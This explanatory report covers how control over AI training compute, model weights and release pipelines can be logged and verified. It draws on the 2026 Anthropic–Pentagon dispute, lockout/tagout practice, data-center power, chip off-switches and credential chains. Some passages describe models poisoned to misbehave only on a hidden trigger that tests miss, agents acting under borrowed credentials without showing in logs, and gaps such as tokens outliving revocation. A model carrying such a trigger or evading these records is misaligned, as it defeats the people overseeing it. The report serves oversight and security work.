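# Logging and verifying who controls shared AI training compute, model weights and deployment pipelines

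## What it means to control compute, weights and a release pipeline

An advanced AI model depends on three assets that many people and organizations share. Training compute is the cluster of AI chips, with its network, storage and job scheduler, that a developer uses to train the model. Model weights are the numbers the model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run or change the model. The deployment pipeline is the series of steps that takes a model, its system prompt (standing instructions that precede a user's text) and its settings from development into use. Logging and verifying control of these assets means keeping records and running tests that let an outsider establish who was able to use or alter each one, and who did. "Control" has several meanings here, and a 2026 dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, the company that makes the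 Claude models, was largely about the differences between them.

### The dispute over Claude

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Department of War (the Pentagon) started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through partner companies' platforms. That fall the Department asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and defended both in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The same day, Hegseth announced that the Department would designate the company a supply chain risk and accused it of seeking a veto over military operations.

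The government's case rested at first on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running system. In a memo of March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Two weeks later, in a court declaration, he called such interference reasonably likely. In April, Anthropic told an appeals court that it could not do this because it loses access to Claude once the Department deploys it and has no remote switch, as Miller and Swift (2026) reported in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*.

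The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the technical facts. Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it hands a model to the Department or a prime contractor. The model then stays fixed. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and must train a new model to replace it, which the Department and outside cloud providers test before approving it for operations. Anthropic also cannot read the prompts. Claude Gov has a monitoring component that records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the component cannot interrupt the model. These facts come from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, rather than from a test on the network. The government did not rebut the declaration.

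The government changed its argument. Michael's next declaration, a week after the first, dealt only with the risk in updates, and the government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern". The government worried that Anthropic might poison a new version, meaning train it to misbehave in some hidden way.

Courts split on the government's designations of Anthropic. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside a designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers adversaries who might sabotage or subvert national security systems. She found no basis for expecting sabotage from Anthropic and concluded that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the government on a separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security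 Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation whatever the motive, as National Law Review explained in *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges also addressed the missing switch, reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Department cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quoted in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read "manipulate" as requiring deceptive or subversive acts, which would exclude openly enforcing a contract.

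Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The government urged the court on November 18 to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably take up the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the Department may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defense work. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

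The two courts were closer on the facts than their rulings suggest. The government no longer claims that Anthropic can reach a copy already running on the Department's network, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that it had abandoned the claim in the D.C. Circuit case too. The remaining concern is that Anthropic could tamper with the next version. Judge Lin observed that many defense vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection, but said nothing pointed to Anthropic doing so. A supplier can therefore have a great deal of control over an update even if it has none over the copy in use.

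### Five senses of control

Legal authority is the right, under law or contract, to decide what happens. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche was making a claim about legal authority when he wrote, in a post that MeriTalk quoted, that "operational control" belongs to the commander-in-chief, not to a tech company. Authority can exist without any means of enforcement. For example, Anthropic's two restrictions were terms in a usage policy, and the company had no technical way to hold the Department to them.

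Possession of a copy is a plainer matter. Once the Department or its contractor has the weights, withdrawing permission does not take them back.

Power to act is the ability to make a system do something, such as start a training run or copy weights, and power to block is the ability to stop others from doing so. The dispute became confused over power to block. In his memo, Michael accused Anthropic of demanding an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that he meant a meeting in December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. A phone call required by contract stops only people who honor the contract, whereas dual authorization, a rule enforced by the system that two authorized people must approve an action, also stops people who would break the contract.

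Knowing how a model is used is the easiest part of control to overlook. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic cannot directly see how the Department uses Claude. If a military strike killed civilians and investigators asked Anthropic whether Claude had helped choose the target, the company would have no records of its own from which to find out, because it cannot see the prompts.

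The answers differ between the copy in use and the version still to come:

| Sense of control | Copy running on the Department's network | Next version, before delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | In dispute: the Department wants any lawful use, and Anthropic's terms excluded two uses | Anthropic decides what to train and offer; the Department decides what to accept |
| Possession of a copy | The Department or its contractor | Anthropic |
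| Power to act | The Department's users and administrators | Anthropic's researchers |
| Power to block | The Department and its contractors | Anthropic can withhold the model; the Department can reject it after testing |
| Knowledge of use | The Department; Anthropic sees no prompts | Anthropic knows how it trained the model; the Department sees how the model behaves in tests |

### Who can touch the three assets

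Researchers on a training cluster submit jobs to a scheduler, the program that decides which chips run what and when. Administrators maintain the scheduler and the operating systems beneath it, so an administrator can often start a job under someone else's name, read stored data, or turn off the logging of either action. If the developer rents the cluster, a cloud company's staff maintain the machines, their firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs a device) and the layer that separates customers from one another. Their actions may be recorded only in the cloud company's logs.

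Weights are stored as files, and many copies of them exist. Training software periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a snapshot of the weights. Evaluation teams keep copies, and the servers that answer users have to load one. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in about 27 minutes. Most customers only send requests and receive answers, so they never hold a copy. The Department's arrangement is an exception because the model goes to the customer or its contractor. Executives may have no login on any of these machines, but they can tell a subordinate who has one to make a copy, and the log will then show the subordinate's name.

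The release pipeline determines which version of a model runs, under which system prompt and behind which filters, so a person who controls it can change what users get without touching the weights. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had some prompts refused because it was using Anthropic's general commercial model rather than one tailored to government work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency suspected malice, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But an engineer with permission to edit a system prompt, or to send traffic to a different version, could cause a similar effect on purpose.

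AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision, also belong on the list. They can write code, launch jobs and edit settings with credentials that a person has lent them, and a log that names only that person doesn't show that an agent acted. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House announced on December 3, 2026, that companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had agreed to announce a process for internal controls by December 31. The process is meant in part to ensure that models do not access systems in unexpected ways.

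### Four questions for the evidence

If a copy of a model's weights turns up on a server where nobody expected it, an investigator has to establish who could have made the copy, who made it, who could have stopped it, and what went unrecorded.

The list of people who could act has to reflect permissions at that hour and include administrators and cloud staff as well as the project's researchers. Identifying who did act requires a record that ties the event to one person, or to one agent and the person answerable for it. To learn who could have stopped the copy, the investigator looks for approvals that the system required and for people who could have cut the connection. Gaps in the records affect the answers to all the other questions, because an empty log may mean that nothing happened or that the machine never kept a log.

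Michael's memo made a claim about who could act but offered little evidence for it. Judge Lin found nothing in the government's record that described, even at a high level, the technical means by which Anthropic could disable Claude. Ramasamy's declaration was better evidence because it described the arrangement in detail and the other side did not rebut it, but it was still one party's account of its own powers. In factories that use lockout, workers shut off a machine's energy source with their own padlocks, then try the start button before reaching in. A claim that a supplier cannot reach a network can be tested in a similar way.

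### Hashes, keys, signatures and tokens

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A program reads the whole file and computes a number of fixed length. The common function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of a 2-terabyte weights file gives an entirely different one. Finding two files with the same hash by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts, or roughly eleven trillion years on a machine making a billion billion attempts a second. An auditor who records the hash of an approved model can therefore check later that the model in use is the same file. The check fails if an intruder can replace both the file and the auditor's record, and it doesn't show whether the approved model was sound.

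A secret key is a long, unpredictable number that lets its holder do things others can't, such as decrypt a file or sign a message. Encrypted weights are useless to a thief without the key, so protecting terabytes of weights partly means protecting a number that would fit on a slip of paper. A copy of a key works as well as the original, and the owner may not notice the copying because the original stays in place. Organizations therefore keep important keys inside hardware that will use the key on request but will not release it. An intruder who can send requests to that hardware can still misuse the key without learning it.

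To make a digital signature, the signer's software hashes a file and transforms the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the result with the matching public key. In a toy version of the RSA scheme, let the public key be the numbers 33 and 3, the secret key 7, and the hash 4. The signer computes 4^7 = 16,384 and divides by 33, and the remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, anyone can compute 16^3 = 4,096 and divide by 33, which leaves the original hash, 4. A forger could recover the secret key here by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys commonly use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody has publicly shown a practical way to split. The security depends on the lack of such a method, so it can weaken. In the same December statement that CNA reported, the White House repeated its assessment that recent cryptographic discoveries by AI companies pose no "immediate and widespread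 threat". A valid signature shows that someone used the secret key on exactly this content, but not who used it. Hardware can sign too, which makes attestation possible: a device signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running.

A token is a credential that a person or program presents to a system as proof of identity. After someone logs in, the system typically issues a session token so they don't have to log in again for each request. Many tokens work for anyone who presents them, and they expire after a set time. Suppose a researcher logs in at 9:00 and receives a token good for eight hours, and an administrator closes the researcher's account at 10:00. If the storage server checks only the token's signature and expiry time, the token still gives access to the weights until 17:00. For those seven hours, the staff list doesn't accurately show who can access the weights.

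### Three harms

Developers discuss theft of weights more openly than any other harm. A thief can run and retrain the model, and the developer may not notice the theft because it still has the original. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, partly to improve the protection of its weights, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Chief executive Dario Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to any incident.

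Secret changes to a model worry its users more than its maker, and the Department's argument ultimately rested on them. Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code, so a buyer depends heavily on tests of behavior. Judge Lin noted that the government never explained why its own testing would be insufficient to find a hidden bias. It could have explained that a model trained to misbehave only on a rare trigger may pass every test that lacks the trigger. Records of who trained the model, on what data and with whose approval can narrow the suspicion where tests cannot. An employee with access to the training data or the system prompt could also make such a change without the company's knowledge.

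Private use by a few insiders leaves the least evidence. A small group with administrators' powers might secretly run a strong model for its own ends, perhaps with the filters off. The weights stay in place and their hash still matches, so checks for theft and tampering find nothing. Only records of jobs, prompts and computing time could reveal the use, and administrators can often switch those records off. On a classified network, even fewer people could notice the misuse. Anthropic sees none of the prompts, so only the Department's own staff and contractors could expose misuse of Claude Gov by a handful of officials.

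## Controlling energy and controlling software access

Industrial lockout lets a single worker prevent anyone else from restarting a machine, because the worker keeps the key to the padlock. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal workplace safety regulator, issued the US lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, in 1989.

OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), the notice that introduced the rule, attributed nearly 10 percent of serious accidents in many industries to uncontrolled energy. In one case, a man was partly inside an asphalt mixer, changing its paddles, when a coworker dusting the control room bumped a toggle switch. The mixer's door closed on the man's head and killed him. OSHA expected the rule to prevent about 122 deaths a year.

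### Locking out a machine

OSHA's current rule, *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, sets a fixed order of steps. Before touching the controls, a worker has to know what kinds of energy the machine uses, how much of each, and how to control them. A single press may run on electricity and compressed air and also hold up a heavy part that could fall. The worker shuts the machine down in the normal way, then moves every energy isolating device, such as a circuit breaker or a valve, to the off position and locks it. Each lock must show who attached it and be strong enough that removing it without the key takes bolt cutters or a similar tool.

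Shutting off a machine's energy supply does not remove the energy already stored in it. In another of the 1989 cases, two workers were repairing a press brake, a machine that bends metal, ten minutes after the power went off, and its flywheel was still turning. They lost control of a metal bar they were using to turn the flywheel, and the bar flew across the workplace and killed a coworker watching from a ladder. Workers therefore have to release or restrain any stored energy after they apply their locks, for instance by draining pressure or lowering a raised part.

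Next they test that the machine is dead. A broken voltage tester shows the same zero as a dead circuit, so Keene State College tells workers to try the tester on a known live source, then on the machine, then on the live source again. If energy could build up again, the checks have to continue until the work ends or the danger passes. After the work, someone checks that tools and people are clear of the machine. Each worker removes their own lock, and the people who use the machine have to be told that the locks are off before it starts. According to OSHA's *LOTO Tutorial*, an employee who is not involved in a procedure has to inspect how others carry it out at least once a year.

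The rule does not count push buttons, selector switches or other control-circuit devices as isolating devices. A stop button only signals a control circuit to cut the power, so a fault or a second button can start the machine again. A trainee in the 1989 notice died while cleaning a flour mixer because a coworker used the wrong switch. If someone had locked the mixer's breaker open, that switch could not have started the mixer.

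By this standard, nearly every control over an AI cluster counts as a push button. A scheduler setting that bars new jobs, a disabled account and a firewall rule are instructions to software, so they hold only while the software works as intended and nobody changes them.

OSHA may soon relax the exclusion. It asked the public about newer control-circuit devices in a 2019 request for information, *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)*. In July 2026 it planned to publish a proposal by November that would probably cover computer-based controls, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda*. A proposal would not change the rule by itself. 3E's *LOTO 4.0* makes the case for a change by noting that the 1989 text predates safety-rated controllers and laser scanners, which can detect a worker and stop a machine within fractions of a second. That is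 a good argument about accidents, but it is weaker when an administrator wants the barrier to fail, which anyone protecting model weights has to plan for.

If an isolating device has nowhere to attach a lock, workers may hang a tag on it with a warning such as "Do Not Operate". The tag's fastener has to withstand a pull of at least 50 pounds, but the tag doesn't hold the switch in place. OSHA requires employers to teach workers that tags "may evoke a false sense of security". If a device can take a lock, an employer who prefers tags has to show that they protect workers equally well, with an extra measure such as removing a valve's handle. Anthropic's two restrictions on military use of Claude were like tags because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

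### Three locks and one shared account

On a large machine, putting every worker's lock on every isolation point becomes unwieldy. Rockford Systems' *Lockout Tagout Products and Solutions*, a vendor's guide, gives the example of eight workers and ten isolation points, which would take 80 locks. A group lockbox reduces this to 18. The crew puts one lock on each of the ten points and drops the keys into a box, and each worker puts a personal lock on the box. At Iowa State University, one member of the crew looks after the box and verifies that the equipment has no power.

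Suppose three technicians, Ana, Ben and Chloe, are repairing a cooling pump. The key to the pump's breaker is in a box, and each of them has put their own lock on it. Ana finishes early and removes her lock. Ben's manager wants the pump running again, so Ben removes his too. Chloe is still working, and her lock keeps the box shut and the pump off. The pump can't be restarted until all three have removed their locks.

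Now suppose the same three people share the password to an administrator account on a training cluster. Any of them can log in and copy the weights, and the other two can't prevent it. If each person is either willing or unwilling to act, the lockbox opens in only one of the 2^3 = 8 possible combinations, while the shared account can be used in the seven where at least one person is willing. If each person independently had a 1 percent chance of misusing their access in a given year, the chance of misuse would be 0.01^3, or one in a million, if all three had to agree, and 1 − 0.99^3, or about 3 percent, with the shared account. One in a million is too optimistic because colleagues aren't independent, since one manager can put pressure on all of them.

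Giving the three technicians separate administrator accounts would help show who acted, but any one of them could still act alone. Extending dual authorization so that all three must approve an action would match the lockbox more closely.

A worker who goes home without removing a lock from the lockbox can hold up a whole factory. OSHA allows the employer to remove the lock, but the employer must verify that the worker is not on site, make all reasonable efforts to contact the worker, and make sure the worker knows about the removal before resuming work. *Flowchart for removal of a lock*, from the California university CSUDH, has a supervisor inspect the equipment and someone call the worker's phone before maintenance staff cut the lock off. An employer therefore has to break a lock to override a worker's power to block, whereas an administrator can take over a colleague's account by resetting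 the password, and the colleague may not find out until the next login.

Shift changes are another weak point. The State of Connecticut's *Shift or Personnel Changes* instructs workers to clear everyone from the danger area and then swap locks one at a time, with each incoming worker applying a lock as soon as the outgoing worker removes one. EHS Today's *Lockout/Tagout Compliance* describes a case in which a worker called Woody removed his locks and left the equipment unattended, and an operator was severely injured and nearly died. The danger in a padlock handover is that protection ends too early, whereas the more common problem with administrator accounts is that the departing person keeps access for too long.

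Contractors complicate both kinds of control. When outside workers service a machine, the two employers must tell each other their lockout procedures. A developer that rents a cluster needs similar information from the cloud company, because that company's staff may be able to restore access that the developer has withdrawn.

### Where access differs from energy

Lockout depends on a complete list of energy sources. Electricity, steam and compressed air arrive through wires and pipes that a worker can trace, count and close. Weights and credentials don't need a continuous supply, so closing a route doesn't affect copies already made. A developer can check every known route to its weights, but inspecting its own systems can't establish that no copy exists elsewhere.

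Anyone who walks past a locked breaker can see the padlock and read the name on it. A software permission is a database entry, which an administrator can change from another country and then change back after copying the weights. An auditor who checks only the current entry will find nothing wrong. Even for physical locks, the shipyard lockout rule, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a coordinator to keep a continuous log of who applied and removed each lock and on what dates. A log like this matters even more for permissions, because they leave no visible mark on the equipment.

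People also have different motives for using the two kinds of control carefully. A mechanic who removes a padlock too early may lose an arm, while a manager who approves a transfer of weights without reading the request usually suffers no harm and may be glad to get it out of the way. A software lockbox therefore doesn't create the fear that makes people careful with a physical one.

Software access that continues after an administrator revokes it is partly analogous to stored energy. For example, the researcher's account closed at 10:00, but their session token worked until 17:00. This happened because the storage server checks tokens without contacting the login system, so it cannot detect that an administrator has closed the account. Companies accept this because such checks are fast and work even when the login system is down. Access can continue for at most the full lifetime of a token.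 If tokens last eight hours and administrators close accounts at random moments, access continues for about four hours on average.

Shorter access token lifetimes help, but a thief with 15 minutes left on a token can still copy about 1.1 terabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, more than half of a 2-terabyte weights file. An hour is enough to copy the whole file twice. If the server checks the token only when a download begins, a token with one second left may be enough to download the whole file. Login systems also commonly issue a longer-lived refresh token, which a program exchanges for a new access token whenever the old one expires. Revoking the refresh token stops the renewals, but the last access token remains valid until it expires.

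Alternatively, the storage server can check every request with the login system. Revocation then takes effect almost immediately, but each request takes longer, and if the login system fails, the server must either reject all requests or allow them unchecked. As a compromise, some companies have the login system notify other servers when an account closes. Microsoft warns that these notices can take up to 15 minutes to arrive with its Entra login service.

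Open connections and running programs can also outlast a person's access. On a typical Linux server, deleting someone's login key does not end an open session, and a training job may continue after its owner's account closes. A model already loaded into the memory of AI chips can keep answering requests after an administrator deletes the weights file or withdraws the key that decrypted it. After closing an account, administrators therefore have to end its sessions, stop its jobs and clear the memory, which is the equivalent of draining the pressure from a machine.

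The comparison is only partial. A flywheel eventually stops and can't make another flywheel. An access token also expires, but its holder may first be able to create a new account or copy the weights, neither of which expires with the token.

### Cutting the power to a data center

Lockout is much better suited to a data center's electricity than to its files, because computation needs a continuous physical supply. It is still difficult because the supply has several layers, and different people can cut each one.

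| Point in the supply | Who can cut it | What may keep the computers running |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | The utility, sometimes on the grid operator's orders; the site's electricians | Batteries, then on-site generation |
| On-site generation | The data center's operator, or the company that owns the power plant | The grid, or batteries for a few minutes |
| Batteries | The site's electricians | A bypass that feeds the computers directly |
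| Emergency power-off button | Anyone who can reach it | Nothing in that room, if the button works; other rooms continue |
| Rack supply | Technicians at the rack; often administrators over the network | A second power feed to the same rack |

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which became law in 2025, requires that before connecting certain new customers, utilities install any equipment they need to cut them off from the grid. Utilities can then use it during firm load shed, when the grid operator orders them to disconnect customers to keep the grid from collapsing. The requirement covers customers connecting to high-voltage transmission lines after December 31, 2025, except critical industrial and natural gas sites. Utility Dive reported that it applies to loads of at least 75 megawatts, but this provision sets no such minimum.

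A separate provision has a threshold of 75 megawatts, unless regulators choose a lower one. It covers sites whose backup generators can meet at least half of their demand and cannot export power. In an emergency, once the grid operator has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it may direct a utility to make such a site either run its generators or reduce its consumption. A data center can comply by starting its generators, without interrupting any computation. The law is designed to protect the grid, so a government that wanted to stop a dangerous training run would need different powers.

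Texas regulators have since added conditions for individual sites and for large computing loads in general. In July 2026 they approved a data center beside a wind farm and required it to cut its consumption rapidly in grid emergencies (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*). That month they also adopted rules on how data centers must ride through brief disturbances in voltage and frequency (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves 'ride-through' rules for data centers*). They softened their wider connection standards in September, but *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) describes changes to a fee and some deadlines, not to the power to disconnect.

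A utility can't switch off a data center's own generators. Many sites have diesel generators for emergencies, and some get much of their regular power from gas turbines or a neighboring plant. The operators of this equipment can shut it down, and a fuel supplier can do so more slowly by ending deliveries.

When one power supply fails, batteries keep the computers running until another starts. They usually last for minutes, which is long enough for diesel generators to start. If an official orders the main breaker opened, the computers may therefore run without interruption and still be running an hour later.

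Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button near the door, mainly for use in a fire. Pressing it normally opens the breakers that feed the room, including those between the batteries and the computers. Anyone standing beside the button can therefore shut the computers down, whatever their login permits. Someone who needs the room to stay off has to lock the breakers open, because OSHA's definition of an energy-isolating device includes breakers but excludes control-circuit devices such as the button.

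Each rack of computers gets its electricity from a power distribution unit, essentially an industrial power strip. A technician can unplug the unit or switch off its breaker. On many units, administrators can also switch individual outlets over the network, so control of the electricity also depends on software credentials. An intruder with the right login could shut down a rack, or turn it back on after an administrator had switched it off remotely.

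If every layer of the power supply fails at once, all computation in the room stops, along with any copying in progress. The weights disappear from the chips' working memory, which holds data only while it has power. A training run loses the work done since its last checkpoint, so a team that saves one every 30 minutes loses at most about half an hour. Checkpoints and finished weights survive on storage drives, and copies in other buildings are unaffected. Passwords and keys remain valid, and a token can still open other systems until it expires. When the power returns, the scheduler may restart the interrupted jobs automatically. To keep a model off after the power is cut, someone therefore has to keep the breakers locked, guard the drives and withdraw the credentials.

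Electricity meters also provide some coarse evidence of what a site has been doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or 0.2 percent of the demand of a 75-megawatt site. A few insiders could probably hide a run of that size in the site's ordinary fluctuations. Even a large, steady load could be a climate simulation rather than AI training, and Ansari found no published study of how often a detector based on power use would raise false alarms.

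### Off-switches inside chips

A chip that someone can disable remotely falls between a physical lock and a software permission, because the barrier is part of the hardware but a secret key controls it.

Ansari describes a proposed chip design with thousands of small security blocks. Each block holds an allowance of computation that shrinks as the chip works. To renew the allowance, the chip generates a random number, and whoever controls the licensing signs a license that includes it. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old license. Each block checks the signature with a public key fixed in the hardware. When the allowance runs out, the blocks shut off logic that the chip needs. Disconnecting the chip from the internet would not keep it running, because it would still need new licenses.

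The circuitry would need 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, or 400 million in total, which is only 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100 chip. But the blocks would be spread across the chip without a protective enclosure. Another design puts all the checks in one guard processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, which is easier to harden but creates a single point of failure. Adapting the H100's existing performance counters would be the cheapest option but, in Ansari's assessment, the weakest against an adversary, because firmware can reach the counters. Ansari concludes that counting computations on the chip itself still requires research and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread.

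Supporters want a way to enforce rules after a sale. Export controls depend on knowing where a chip ends up and who uses it, but Ansari points out that the controls provide no way to find out. A chip that needed regular licenses would be worth much less to a smuggler, since the licensor could refuse to renew them.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes built-in off-switches. In an August 2025 post, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they would give hackers and hostile governments a single point of failure to attack and would damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US encryption chip designed to give the government access to private communications, in which researchers found security flaws. He also rejected the comparison with phones that can be erased remotely, because the phone's owner chooses and controls that feature.

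His objection is strong against any scheme in which one key controls many chips. Anyone who stole the signing key could license smuggled chips indefinitely, and a licensor could shut down a lawful customer by refusing to sign. Splitting the key among several organizations would make both harder, but buyers would still depend on those organizations for every renewal. The benefit is also limited, because disabling a chip does not erase weights in storage, and anyone with a copy can load it onto chips that lack the switch.

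Congress has concentrated on tracking chips, which would give the government knowledge but not the power to block. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026. Press accounts differ on what the bill requires. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, the committee's version did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote disabling and accepted some existing business practices as security mechanisms. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relayed a release from the House committee on China, described location verification as mandatory. Both accounts could be right if companies must verify where their chips are but may choose how.

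Two months later the Senate passed a separate bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected from smugglers they expose, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. By November the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included the Chip Security Act and two other measures on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. The Trump administration had commented on the measures without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

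The three measures are close to becoming law. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed to include them in the final defense bill with minimal changes, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported the same day that the legislation would require location trackers on some chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures, wants every exported chip tagged so that officials can tell which country it goes to. Such a tracker could reveal that a chip had reached a smuggler, but the smuggler could still use the chip.

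## Personal credentials: tying an action to one person

A person can request a weights file from anywhere, so the storage system can identify them only by their credential. Companies therefore build a chain of checks that starts when they hire someone and ends, perhaps years later, with a log entry. Each check relies on the earlier ones, so a mistake at hiring affects every later entry for that person.

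### From a passport to a log entry

Suppose Maya, a researcher, reads a checkpoint. When the developer hired her, someone compared her face with her passport and created an account in her name. This identity check can fail completely. In 2024, KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean operative. He had used a stolen American identity to pass a background check and four video interviews, and his logins were technically valid.

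Maya also registers a hardware security key, a small device that plugs into her laptop. The device generates a secret key that never leaves it and gives the login system the matching public key. At each login the system sends a random number, Maya enters a PIN and touches the device, and the device signs the number together with the website's address. A fake login page has a different address, so a signature made there is useless on the real site. A thief who takes the device also needs the PIN. Devices that follow the FIDO2 standard lock after at most eight wrong guesses in a row, so the thief has at most an 8 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN. Maya's birth year would be much easier to guess, and the PIN gives no protection against a colleague she has told it to.

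Her laptop identifies itself to the company's network with its own secret key, which is stored in a security chip. Management software on the laptop reports whether the disk is encrypted and the updates are current. That software runs on top of the operating system, so malware that controls the operating system can falsify the report.

Once Maya and her laptop have passed these checks, the company's certificate authority, a server that certifies identities, signs a certificate linking a new public key to her account until 22:00. The short lifetime limits the damage if someone steals the certificate's secret key. But the certificate authority is a weak point for the whole company, because an administrator who controls it can issue a certificate in Maya's name and use it to read the weights without her involvement.

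Maya's software exchanges the certificate for a session token. The storage system checks the token's signature and expiry time, looks up whether her group may read the checkpoint, sends the file and logs her account name.

| Step | What a successful check proves | What the company still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check at hiring | Someone presented a convincing document | The document is genuine, and the same person comes to work |
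| Hardware security key | Someone had the registered device and its PIN | That person is Maya |
| Managed laptop | The machine has the laptop's secret key | No malware controls it, and Maya is using it |
| Short-lived certificate | The authority linked this key to Maya's account | Nobody misused the authority |
| Session token | The sender has a token issued to Maya's account | Nobody copied it |
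| Access decision | The rules let Maya's account read the file | The rules are up to date, and she has a proper reason |

The log entry shows only that a valid token for Maya's account fetched the file at 14:05. An investigator who concludes that Maya copied the weights relies on every assumption in the right-hand column.

### When someone else uses the credential

In December 2023, a Google employee scanned the badge of Linwei Ding, a software engineer, at the entrance to his US office on three days when Ding was in China. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be at work, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* describes the employee as an intern. The door system correctly recognized Ding's badge, and Google discovered the deception only by reviewing camera footage.

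Google had a chain of checks much like Maya's. It authenticated each device, required two-factor login, limited sensitive files to particular groups and logged file transfers. It also had an alarm for when an employee's badge and login were used in different places. Google automatically restricted network access for employees traveling to China, which gave Ding a reason to hide his trip there.

Ding used his own access for the theft, so he needed no false identity. Starting in May 2022, he copied confidential material into the Apple Notes app on his Google laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. According to the indictment, he took more than 1,000 files over about a year, although Mint reported that at trial prosecutors put the number at more than 500. The files described the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers, not model weights.

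The uploads were in Google's network records, but routing the data through Apple Notes helped Ding avoid immediate detection. Google first noticed a later upload, on December 2, 2023. On December 8, Ding signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted all the Google information he held. That same day, the colleague scanned Ding's badge for the third time. About three weeks later, Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors as the chief executive of a Chinese startup. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one. Better authentication would not have helped, because Ding was using his own account.

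A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reported a sentence of one year minus a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret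 theft*. Transfer logs can establish which account moved a file and when, but they are poor evidence of whom the user meant to benefit.

Unlike Ding, who knew about the borrowed badge, the owner of a stolen token is usually unaware of the theft. Malware can copy a session token after Maya has logged in, so her hardware key doesn't prevent this. Okta, which runs login systems for other companies, disclosed in 2023 that an intruder had taken over sessions at five customers using session tokens found in files that customers had sent to its support desk. The intruder got in through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Okta concluded that the account's password had most likely leaked from an employee's personal Google account, where it had been saved while the employee was using a work laptop.

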